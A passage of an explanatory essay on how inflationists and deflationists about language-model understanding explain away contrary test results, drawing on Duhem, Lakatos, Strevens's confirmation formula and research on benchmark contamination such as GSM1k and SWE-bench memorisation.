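# How Both Sides of the Debate over Language Model Understanding Explain Away Contrary Evidence

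## The dispute, and why one test rarely settles it

Researchers disagree about whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, understand any of the text they handle. Test results have not ended the disagreement, partly because each side can explain results that seem to count against it. A sceptic can suggest that a model passed a hard exam because its training text included the questions, and a defender can suggest that a model failed an easy puzzle because the puzzle measured something other than understanding. Both kinds of explanation are sometimes right, so researchers can't dismiss either kind outright.

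### What a language model is

A language model is an artificial neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by numerical weights. It works on text cut into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages of training. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and code, often trillions of words, and adjust the weights so that it gives better estimates of

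P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given the ones before it. After "To be or not to", a trained model might give the highest probability to "be". To produce text, it adds a probable token to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation. The product of this stage continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers train it further on sample prompts (a prompt is the text a user supplies) paired with good responses, and then on human rankings of its answers.

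Two features of this process contribute to the arguments over test results. The training text is so large that it may contain the questions a tester later asks, and the model receives tokens rather than letters.

### Inflationists and deflationists

In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues name the two camps. Inflationists hold that at least some attributions of mental states or capacities to language models are correct or appropriate, and deflationists deny this. Grzankowski and colleagues defend a modest inflationism themselves. They offer the distinction as a rough guide, because few writers take one side on everything. A person can credit a model with beliefs but deny that it has experiences. Most authors argue about one capacity, so a "deflationist" is usually a deflationist about that capacity.

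In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. They define understanding as recovering i from e. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. A system trained only to predict strings of text gets the expressions without the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn to pair them, however much text it processes.

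They illustrate the argument with an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two stranded English speakers, learns to predict one speaker's replies, and then cuts the cable and poses as that speaker. The octopus manages small talk, but when the other speaker is chased by a bear and, holding a couple of sticks, asks how to make a weapon, it cannot help because it has never connected the words "bear" or "stick" with anything.

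In 2023, Anders Søgaard defended the opposing view, at least for word meanings. He argued that because people talk about the same fairly stable world, the statistics of which words occur together mirror relations among the things the words stand for. For instance, text-trained models arrange colour words in nearly the same geometry as models of human colour perception arrange colours. If two arrangements have the same shape, laying one over the other shows which word goes with which colour. Søgaard cites evidence that this works with a little supervision and expects it to work with none. His position conflicts with Bender and Koller's on reference, since they deny that the octopus could learn what "rope" refers to. The positions don't conflict on every point, because a model could match words to things and still miss what a speaker intends.

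Bender and Koller's argument is theoretical, but they also predict that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". They tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" That failure fits their view, but a sensible answer from a later model would not clearly contradict it. A deflationist could reply that the test was not sensitive enough, or that the web is full of advice about bears. They could also point out that Bender and Koller's claim covers only systems trained purely on string prediction, while a modern chatbot has also been through posttraining.

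### How evenly the field divides

The best-known measure of opinion is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran it in May and June 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, and asked respondents whether they agreed that some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

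The percentages in this split cover only the 327 respondents who had co-authored at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, minus those who took no side. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports it as a split among 480 people, which is the number who completed the survey. The 327 were about 5% of the researchers who qualified. The near-tie also partly reflects who answered. 61% agreed in the United States and 31% in Europe, and Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the membership of the field's main professional association. A more representative sample might well have leaned towards "no".

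The question was about what is possible in principle, so respondents who said yes were not crediting any existing model with understanding. Michael and colleagues left "understand" undefined on purpose, and only 3–5% of respondents rejected any of the questions about understanding as ill-posed. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also train on images or other non-text data. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding, even in principle. Some respondents must therefore believe that a model could learn to understand from text even though no text-only test could measure it.

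The dispute still appears unsettled. *Research Community Perspectives on “Intelligence” and Large Language Models* (2025) surveyed 303 researchers from several fields and found that 29% regarded current systems as intelligent, though intelligence and understanding are different questions. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), Shevlin describes experts on the subject as "deeply divided".

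### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in 1965. Competence is usually defined as the knowledge behind an ability, and performance as the behaviour that expresses it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the distinction with a student who scores well by cheating, without knowing the subject, and another who knows the subject but fails from nerves. The usual definition of competence is awkward for language models, because whether they know anything is part of the dispute. Millière and Rathkopf therefore define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

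Psychologists who study people use the distinction to discount both successes and failures. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers who study language models use it almost entirely to discount successes, and suspect bias unless somebody can justify the asymmetry. Part of the justification is that a system trained on much of the internet has more chances to "cheat" than any student. That is a reason to examine successes more carefully, but it doesn't show that a given failure came from a fair test.

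The phrase "ideal conditions" leaves unclear what kind of help is allowed. A student who cannot solve a problem mentally may solve it at once with pen and paper, and most teachers would say the student had the ability all along. They would not say so of a student who succeeds only when somebody supplies each step. Where a researcher draws the line between removing an obstacle and solving the problem for the model can decide whether the model's failure counts.

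### What a failed prediction refutes

To get from a score to a competence, then, a researcher needs assumptions about the test. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made the general point about physics in a work of 1904–5. An experiment, Duhem argued, never condemns a hypothesis on its own, only the group of hypotheses that produced the prediction. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, gives the logic. Let T be a theory, A the auxiliary hypotheses that connect it to the experiment, and O the predicted observation:

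- If T and A, then O.
- Not O.
- Therefore, not both T and A.

At least one of the two is false, and logic does not identify which.

For a deflationist about reasoning, T might be "this model cannot reason", A "the questions were new to it and their wording did not give the answers away", and O "it will do no better than chance". For an inflationist, T might be "this model can reason", A "the test requires no other ability that the model lacks", and O "it will do well". If the score contradicts either side's prediction, that side can give up A and keep T.

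Duhem still thought it could be unreasonable to keep defending a theory. For years, Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the theory that light consists of particles by changing and adding auxiliary hypotheses. The theory predicted that light would travel faster in water than in air. When Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water, Biot gave the theory up. He could have adjusted it again without contradiction, but Duhem thought this would have shown a lack of good sense.

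Duhem had confined the thesis to physics. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to all knowledge, including mathematics and logic, and wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if one changes enough elsewhere. Gillies accepts the extension to other sciences, and even to logic, but not the idea that every test puts all of knowledge at stake. A real prediction depends on a limited group of hypotheses. Astronomers who calculated the orbit of Uranus, for example, did not rely on the assumption that bees make honey from nectar. In tests of language models, the group is often small enough to write down, and researchers can check many of the hypotheses separately.

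The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos turned the logical point into an account of how scientists behave over years. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) applies this account to neural networks as models of the brain. Lakatos held that scientists work within research programmes. Each has a hard core of assumptions that its members do not give up without leaving the programme, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they test and revise. When a prediction fails, they revise the belt. A programme is progressive if its revisions lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only accommodate results that have already come in. According to *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), the criterion for a single revision is whether the theory and the new assumption together explain more than before, or merely reinterpret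 the awkward result.

The dispute over language models fits this pattern fairly well. "Predicting text cannot produce understanding" is a candidate for a hard core, and "the questions had leaked" belongs in a protective belt. The fit is loose because individual researchers, as Michael and colleagues found, "cannot be cleanly split into these camps". Judging a programme by Lakatos's scheme also takes a long time. He thought that every theory faces anomalies from birth, and *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) stresses that he allowed for a programme without recent successes to recover and overtake its rivals. The scheme can show that one side has been making excuses for a decade, but it is less useful for deciding how far a single surprising result should move each side when it has just appeared.

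### Neptune and Vulcan

Gillies compares two similar cases from astronomy. In the 1840s, the observed path of Uranus, then the most distant known planet, differed from the path astronomers had calculated using Newton's theory. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and changed an auxiliary hypothesis, the number of planets. They calculated the mass and position an unseen planet would need to explain the discrepancy. In 1846, observers found Neptune less than one degree from the predicted position.

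Mercury presented a similar problem. The point at which it comes closest to the Sun was advancing slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. In 1898 Simon Newcomb put the excess at about 41 seconds of arc per century, less than an eightieth of a degree. Le Verrier had tried the same remedy as before, proposing a planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun, but nobody could find it. This time the fault lay in the hard core, Newton's theory itself. General relativity, which Einstein proposed as a replacement in 1915, gave an excess of about 43 seconds, within Newcomb's margin of error.

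Le Verrier explained away contrary evidence in the same way both times, and nothing in the form of his reasoning showed in advance which attempt would succeed. Vulcan was a respectable idea when he proposed it, because it gave astronomers something definite to look for. It would have become ad hoc if they had kept it after the searches failed, say by supposing that the planet was invisible. A researcher who explains away an awkward test result has likewise done nothing wrong yet. The explanation's merit depends on whether it has consequences beyond that result and whether anybody checks them.

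### A passed exam and a failed letter count

Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on tests from other instructors. The tutor thinks the student may simply have memorised the answers to recurring questions. When a model passes a professional exam whose past papers are online, a deflationist can likewise argue that the questions leaked into the training data, a problem known as contamination, and that the model memorised the answers. If that explains the mark, the model should do clearly worse on equally hard questions written after its training ended. If it does about as well on the new questions, the deflationist needs another explanation.

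The corresponding inflationist example is a well-known failure of 2024 and 2025, when chatbots often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues attribute the error to tokenisation, which splits text into chunks called tokens. A model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters, so they compare the failure to a limit of perception more than one of thought. If this explanation is right, the same model should stumble over other tasks that depend on single letters. It should do better when the user types the word with spaces between the letters, and it should be able to count whole words in a list.

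The last of these is risky for the inflationist, because Millière and Rathkopf note that language models struggled to count reliably anyway unless they could run code or were given elaborate prompts to work step by step. If a model correctly spells "strawberry" letter by letter and still reports two r's, it has miscounted, and tokenisation does not explain the error.

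## How far a contrary result should move each side

When a language model miscounts the r's in a word, an inflationist's confidence should fall by some amount, even if tokenisation might be to blame. Duhem's argument doesn't determine how much, because it shows only that when a prediction fails, the theory and its auxiliary hypotheses cannot all be true. Probability theory can divide the blame between them, depending on how confident a person was in each before the test.

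### Strevens's formula

The philosopher Michael Strevens published a simple formula for this in 2001. Let h be the hypothesis that a model has some competence, a the auxiliary hypothesis that the test is fair, and d the result that the model fails. A fair test, for this purpose, is one that a model with the competence would pass. P(h) is the probability a person gives to h before the test, and P(a|h) is the probability they give to a on the supposition that h is true. The derivation takes four steps:

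- If h and a were both true, the model would have passed. It failed, so at least one of them is false.
- Strevens assumes that the failure bears on h only by ruling out this combination. The new probability of h, P(h|d), is then the probability of h given that h and a are not both true.
- The probability that both are true is P(a|h)P(h), so the probability that they are not is 1 − P(a|h)P(h).
- If h is true, the test must have been unfair. Before the test, that combination had probability P(h)(1 − P(a|h)).

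Dividing the last quantity by the one before it gives

P(h|d) = P(h)(1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h)P(h)).

Suppose an inflationist is initially 80% confident that a model has the competence, so P(h) = 0.8. If they think the test is as likely to be unfair as fair, P(a|h) is 0.5, and the failure lowers their confidence to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. If they have checked the test carefully and put P(a|h) at 0.95, their confidence falls to 0.04/0.24, or about 0.17. The model, the questions and the score are the same in both cases, but the failure lowers their confidence more in the second because they have checked the auxiliary hypothesis that the test is fair.

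It takes work to make the probability that a test is fair as high as 0.95. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format, tokenisation, context length (how much text the model must handle at once) and limits on output among the things that can affect a model's performance. If a tester is 90% sure of having dealt with each of these four, and the problems arise independently, the test is fair with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A failure then lowers the inflationist's confidence from 80% to 58%.

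The failure also lowers confidence in the test. If the test's fairness is independent of the model's competence, confidence in h falls from 0.5 to 0.17, or from 0.95 to only 0.79, so whichever hypothesis had less support loses more. But h always loses some support unless P(a|h) is zero. An inflationist who blames the test and stays exactly as confident as before has made an arithmetical mistake, unless they have since established that the test was unfair.

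### One success and one failure

The formula is easier to use with odds, the probability that h is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. After a failure, the probability that h is false is (1 − P(h)) divided by the same denominator as before. The denominators cancel, leaving

odds of h after a failure = odds before × (1 − P(a|h)).

A success threatens the opposite hypothesis, that the model lacks the competence. Let c be the auxiliary hypothesis that the test was clean, meaning that a model without the competence would not pass it. The same reasoning multiplies the odds of not-h by 1 − P(c|not-h), which is the same as dividing the odds of h:

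odds of h after a success = odds before ÷ (1 − P(c|not-h)).

To judge how much a result counts, both sides need to estimate how likely it would be if the model understands and how likely it would be if the model doesn't. A deflationist weighing a failure, for example, must estimate how likely the test was to give a competent model a fair chance, even while doubting that this model is competent.

Suppose an inflationist puts the odds that a model understands language at 4 to 1, a deflationist puts them at 1 to 4, and both learn that the model has failed one test and passed another. Assume the tests are independent, meaning that a flaw in one makes a flaw in the other no more likely. In the first case, both give a probability of 0.5 that the failed test is fair and 0.5 that the passed test is clean. The failure halves each person's odds and the success doubles them, so both end with the odds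 they started with.

In the second case, each person assigns 0.9 to the test whose result they like and 0.3 to the other. For the inflationist, the failure multiplies the odds by 0.7 and the success multiplies them by 10. For the deflationist, the failure multiplies the odds by 0.1 and the success multiplies them by about 1.4.

| | Odds at the start | After the failure | After the success | Final probability of competence |
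|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, inflationist | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Case 1, deflationist | 1 to 4 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Case 2, inflationist | 4 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 28 to 1 | about 97% |
| Case 2, deflationist | 1 to 4 | 1 to 40 | 1 to 28 | about 3% |

In the second case, the same two results have pushed the two people further apart, though neither has miscalculated. They would do better to argue about the tests than about the model. If separate checks persuaded the inflationist to accept the deflationist's figures for both tests, the inflationist would end at about 36% instead of 97%. The deflationist would remain at 3%, so they would still disagree, but both would have moved in the same direction.

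### Gershman on rational resistance

Psychologists have seen people react to evidence as in the second case. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to read about two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Each group became more convinced of its original view. Many social psychologists took such findings as a sign of irrationality, but Gershman (2018) argues in *How to never be wrong* that this reaction can be rational. A reader who suspects researchers of slanting their findings can treat the unwelcome study as further evidence of slant, and even a perfectly consistent reasoner with that suspicion would become more convinced.

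Resistance of this kind is rational if a person starts with a strong belief in the central hypothesis and has auxiliary hypotheses that make the awkward result highly probable. Gershman traces the second condition to two features of a person's beliefs, sparsity and determinism. Sparsity means that only a few auxiliary hypotheses have much probability, and determinism means that each of those few predicts the result with near certainty. Gershman reviews evidence that everyday theories have both features, but does not claim that people reason perfectly, and grants that wishful thinking could explain many of the same findings. So a researcher's refusal to change their mind isn't enough to show that they are irrational. Nor is it a sign that they are right, since Gershman gives the same account of people who believe conspiracy theories.

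Gershman describes an experiment by Dorfman and colleagues in which participants faced a problem similar to that of leaked test questions. They chose between two mines, each of which yielded gold or rocks with a fixed probability. In one condition a "tycoon" secretly replaced the contents with gold on some trials, and in another a "bandit" replaced them with rocks. Participants learned more from finding rocks in the tycoon condition than in the bandit condition, which was sensible because the tycoon never left rocks. A deflationist who suspects leaks is in much the same position as a participant facing the tycoon, because a leak can turn a failure into a success but will rarely do the reverse. An inflationist who suspects unfair tests is in the position of a participant facing the bandit. Either can reasonably give more weight to one kind of result if they have grounds for thinking the interference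 they suspect is common.

Having a plausible excuse for each failure may not be enough to explain away several. If a model fails five independent tests, each with an even chance of having been fair, an inflationist who began with odds of 4 to 1 that the model understands should end at 1 to 8, or about 11%. If one possible flaw shared by all five tests, such as depending on individual letters, would explain every failure, the odds fall only to 2 to 1, as they would after one failure. Weber and Crocker (1983) found a similar pattern with stereotypes. People revised a stereotype more when the traits that contradicted it were spread over many members of a group than when they were concentrated in a few, whom people could set aside as exceptions.

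### When an explanation is ad hoc

Gershman judges a hypothesis by only two quantities, its prior probability (how probable it was before the result) and its likelihood (how probable it makes the result). In his analysis, an auxiliary hypothesis is "ad hoc" if it has a low prior and a high likelihood. Used this way, the term is not a criticism, and he calls Neptune a classic example.

Wilcox (2023), in *Ad hocness, accommodation and consilience*, reserves "ad hoc" for unsuccessful attempts to rescue a hypothesis, so the term covers the proposal of Vulcan but not that of Neptune. Wilcox describes a trade-off in every rescue. Adding an auxiliary hypothesis a to a central hypothesis h makes the evidence e more probable, with P(e|h and a) greater than P(e|h). But unless a was already certain given h, the two together are less probable than h alone. One of Wilcox's examples is a creationist, in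 a story told by the comedian Bill Hicks, who says that God planted dinosaur fossils to test people's faith. This explanation accounts for the fossils perfectly, but it adds a very improbable claim to the hypothesis it is meant to save.

Explanations of test results also vary in plausibility. For many exams, it is quite believable that the questions had been on a public website for two years before the model was trained. A secret leak of an unpublished exam to the developer would explain a high mark just as well, but it needs evidence of its own. In Strevens's formula, an excuse helps only to the extent that it was probable beforehand. If a secret leak is the only way the test could have been contaminated, P(c|not-h) stays close to 1 and the success counts almost in full.

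Other philosophers doubt that probabilities capture what scientists mean by "ad hoc". Schindler (2017), in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, rejects both the view that a hypothesis is ad hoc when it lacks independent empirical support and the view that the label is subjective, and proposes a standard based on coherence. *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses* (2022) recommends giving the term little weight because scientists apply it according to taste and can withdraw it once new data arrive. The possibility of withdrawal is a weaker objection than it seems, because an excuse can be ad hoc when a researcher first offers it, with only the awkward result to support it, and stop being ad hoc when somebody finds the leaked questions. Until then, the researcher was entitled to believe the excuse only as far as the evidence available at the time supported it.

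### Objections to the formula

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's simplifying assumption is much stronger than it looks. The assumption is that a failure bears on h only by ruling out the combination of h and a. In the case of a failed test, this is exactly right only if a competent model taking an unfair test is as likely to fail as a model without the competence. Write u for the first of these probabilities and v for the second. With no assumption about how they compare, a failure multiplies the odds of competence by

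(1 − P(a|h)) × u/v.

The extra factor can matter a good deal. Suppose tokenisation makes letter counting harder, but a model that can count would still succeed half the time, while one that can't count always fails. Then u/v is 0.5. An inflationist who starts at 80% and gives the test an even chance of being fair should drop to 50%, not the 67% they would reach without the factor, because tokenisation only partly excuses the failure. Leaving the factor out can also make the drop too large. On a single true-or-false question, a model that guesses fails only half the time. If the competent model would certainly fail an unfair version, u/v is 2, and with P(a|h) at 0.5 the failure leaves the odds unchanged.

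Strevens replied that the formula is meant to isolate the part of the evidence's effect on h that comes from refuting the combination. Any other effect on h needs a separate calculation. The factor u/v is one way to do that calculation, so the reply seems fair as a defence of the formula, though it gives less support to using the formula alone. Gershman suggests that cases where the other effects matter are probably rare, but in model testing they are likely to include every short test and every obstacle that a model can sometimes overcome.

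Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, raises a more basic objection to both the formula and its corrected version. Both start from prior probabilities, and Sober doubts that many of these have an objective value. For example, nobody can say how probable Newton's theory is, given that there are seven planets. If a prior is only one person's degree of belief, Sober argues, it gives other people no reason to blame one hypothesis more than the other. This objection applies to the two people in the worked cases, whose starting odds had no particular basis.

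Sober proposes comparing only likelihoods. In Sober's example, a company in Madison tries out its tuberculosis test on 1,000 people known to have the disease and 1,000 known not to have it, and gets 997 positive results in the first group and 2 in the second. A rival company in Middleton gets 990 and 5 with its own test. A new patient, Newman, then tests positive, but nobody knows which company's kit the clinic used. If the kit is from Madison, a positive result is about 499 times as probable with tuberculosis as without it. If the kit is from Middleton, it is 198 times as probable. Either way, the result strongly favours tuberculosis, but it is almost useless for working out which kit was used. The evidence therefore bears very differently on the hypothesis that Newman has tuberculosis and the auxiliary hypothesis about the kit, and Sober needs no prior probability for either.

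The method works because the companies calibrated their kits on people whose condition they knew. Galileo similarly tested his telescope on the flags of approaching ships and inscriptions on distant buildings, where he could check what he saw, before he turned it on Jupiter. Testers of language models have no agreed examples of models that understand and models that don't, because that is the question in dispute. But they can still calibrate parts of a test. For example, they could add some of the questions to a small model's training data and measure how much its score rises.

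Without that kind of calibration, likelihoods are little help in judging whether a model is competent. Three combinations predict that a model will fail: it is competent and the test was unfair, it is not competent and the test was fair, or it is not competent and the test was unfair. If all three make the failure equally probable, the failure doesn't favor any of them. Sober gives an example of such a tie, in which an evil demon makes salamis look like printed pages, but considers ties exceptional in science. They are probably much more common in model testing, at least until someone checks separately whether the test is fair.

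The likelihood method is also harder to apply to "the model does not understand" than to "Newman does not have tuberculosis", because only the second claim gives a definite probability to a positive result. A model that lacks understanding might recite stored answers, follow hints in the wording or guess, and each would produce different scores. The likelihood of the general claim is an average over all the possibilities, weighted by how probable each is if the claim is true. Sober acknowledges that such weights often have no objective value. The method therefore works best when a deflationist names a specific alternative to competence.

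### Degrees, partial scores and the meaning of h

All these calculations treat competence as something a model either has or lacks. But a model might add three-digit numbers reliably and rarely get ten-digit sums right. Its failures on the long sums would count against the claim that it can add long numbers, but would barely affect the claim that it can add short ones. A researcher can replace h with a range of levels of competence and give each a probability, but then has to say what scores to expect at each level.

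Few scores are plain passes or failures. If an inflationist expected 90% and the model gets 62%, the score is surprising but not impossible, so it does not strictly refute any combination of hypotheses. Excuses also differ in how much of a score they can explain, and describing a test simply as "clean" or "not clean" hides this. If a tenth of the questions on a four-option multiple-choice test had leaked, a model without the competence that remembered those answers and guessed the rest should score about 32.5%. A leak of that size could explain a score of 33% but not one of 85%.

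The formula also assumes that both sides mean the same thing by h. A model that matched colour words to colours would support Søgaard's claim about word meanings but would be little evidence of understanding as Bender and Koller define it. Two people could therefore agree on what the model can do and still report very different odds for "understanding". If one of them defines understanding so that models with and without it would give the same answers on every test, the likelihoods are always equal and no score can change that person's odds.

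## Putting successes down to memorised test items

A deflationist who suspects that a model's training data contained the test items gives less weight to a high score. In the odds formula, this suspicion lowers P(c|not-h), the probability that the test was clean if the model lacks the competence. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, a success multiplies the odds of competence by 1.25 instead of 10.

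A deflationist who puts a success down to memorisation might mean that the training data contained exact copies of the test items, reworded versions of them, or just similar material. Each claim is harder to refute than the one before. A researcher with access to the data can search it for copies with a simple program. Searching for rewordings requires comparing meanings, which takes far more computing power and some judgement. Nobody can show that the data held nothing similar, because trillions of words will include something like almost any question a tester could write.

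### Searching for exact copies

Developers usually search for test items in the training data by matching n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A program lists every run of, say, 13 words in the test items and flags any training document that contains one of them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes an early use. The researchers ignored capitalisation and punctuation, and cut each matching run out of the training data along with a 200-character window around it. A bug stopped the filter from working on long documents such as books. The researchers also labelled each test item "dirty" if it overlapped with the training data and "clean" if it didn't, and concluded that GPT-3 was "relatively insensitive to contamination".

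The filter in *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) still uses this method, flagging any document that shares even one 13-gram with a test item, but the paper acknowledges that this catches only verbatim overlap. Matching can also raise false alarms. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two different algebra questions that share only their list of answer options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on).

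Finding test items in a model's training data doesn't show that they raised its score. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimated the effect by comparing each model's score on the whole test with its score on only the items that didn't overlap with the training data. For HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the paper estimated that the overlap was heavy and raised scores considerably. For Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, it estimated that 52% of the items overlapped, with virtually no effect on the score.

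With enough computing power, researchers can remove the copies and train again. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a way of selecting training text that improved test scores. To check that leaks weren't the reason, the researchers deleted every row of data that shared a 13-gram with the tests, which was 0.13% of 630 million rows. They then trained a model with 1.34 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch, and the improvement remained. Their claim that such a model "cannot have memorized" the test items is too strong, since reworded items could have passed the filter, but the experiment does deal with exact copies.

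Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders must look for signs of copying in a model's output. The clearest recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects. The model reads a description of a problem and must change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three models reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks. For one task, Gemini 3 Flash gave the line numbers of the change from the task's ID alone.

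GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter. Programming skill alone would be unlikely to produce that name, so this success is evidence of memory. It doesn't show how much of the model's overall score came from memory.

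OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of leaks. The best models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80% must have passed some broken ones. That could be another sign of memorisation, but some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes.

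### How many copies it takes

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (January 2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reported the effects of deliberately leaking a test into training data. They used MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. They trained small models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch, and added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test to the training text.

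Models that saw ten or fewer copies of the test problems scored about as badly as models that saw none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. A hundred copies come to about 140 million tokens, or 2% of the largest model's training text. The researchers then reworded the problems while keeping the numbers, and separately changed the numbers while keeping the wording. Either change brought scores down to between 0% and 0.04%, however many copies the models had seen, which shows that they had memorised the solutions but could not adapt them to altered problems.

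Randomness also disrupted recitation. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At zero, the model always takes the most probable one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models that had seen few copies. It cut the scores of models that had seen 1,000 copies by a factor of about 40, leaving them no better than uncontaminated models. One wrong token can derail a recited solution, and long solutions give more chances for this to happen. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a related sign of contamination. When a contaminated model answered the same leaked question many times, its answers kept returning to a single path, while its repeated answers to other questions varied. A tester can check for this without seeing the training data, though a model might also repeat itself on questions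 that are easy for it.

The threshold of 100 copies probably doesn't carry over to large models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and that training on more fresh text weakened the effect. Even one copy made the solutions easier for a model to predict, though it took many more before the model could reproduce them. Their models were also too weak to solve MATH problems without having seen the solutions, so the experiment can't show how memorisation and ability combine in a model that has both.

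### Writing new questions to match the old

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models had memorised GSM8k, a public collection of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. They had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. If a model had memorised GSM8k, it should do worse on GSM1k.

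That inference holds only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. The researchers matched the two sets on the number of steps and the size of the answers. When people were shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models that predated GSM8k, and so could not have memorised it, scored about the same on both sets.

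Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved over half of the new problems.

A little algebra shows how much memorisation such a gap implies. Let L be the share of the old test that a model has memorised, and assume it answers all of those items correctly. Let b be its score on new items, and assume it does equally well on the old items it hasn't memorised. Then

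old score = L + (1 − L)b, so old score − new score = L(1 − b).

A model that scores 66% on the old test and 60% on the new one would have memorised 0.06/0.4, or 15%, of the old items. A model with no ability at all would have needed to memorise 66% of the old items to get the same score on the old test. For a model that scores 95% on new items, the gap can't exceed five points even if it memorised every old one. The small gaps of the best models therefore show that the models could solve such problems without a leak, but not that their training data were clean.

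Zhang and colleagues think ability is the more likely explanation for the small gaps, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for just one model. They also doubt that leaks explain all the large gaps. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36, and one model with a large gap assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers may have trained it on data built to resemble the test, or picked the version that scored best on the test.

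### Reworded versions

A model trained on a reworded test question has still seen the question. One GSM8k problem begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" and asks what Janet earns by selling the eggs left over after breakfast and baking. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite it so that the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day", with the same numbers and the same answer. The two versions never share more than four consecutive words, so a search for shared 13-word runs would miss the match. In tests on other benchmarks, a search for shared 10-word runs caught none of the rewritten items.

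Training Llama 2, a model with 13 billion parameters, on reworded GSM8k problems raised its score on the originals from 28.7% to 95.3%. In the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, a model that had memorised a problem failed when the problem was reworded. The results probably differ because Llama 2 had already learned a great deal of English and could connect two wordings of the same problem, while the much smaller models in that experiment could only continue a familiar string.

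Rewordings also occur by accident. Yang and colleagues found a question in the MATH test set about how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and one in the official training set about how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such semantic duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their data. They searched all the data for its later stages of training and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. Their definition covers more than rewordings. A training item counts as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, so a more general problem can qualify. The search had two steps:

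- A program turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picked out the training items closest to each test item.
- A language model judged whether each of these candidates was really a duplicate.

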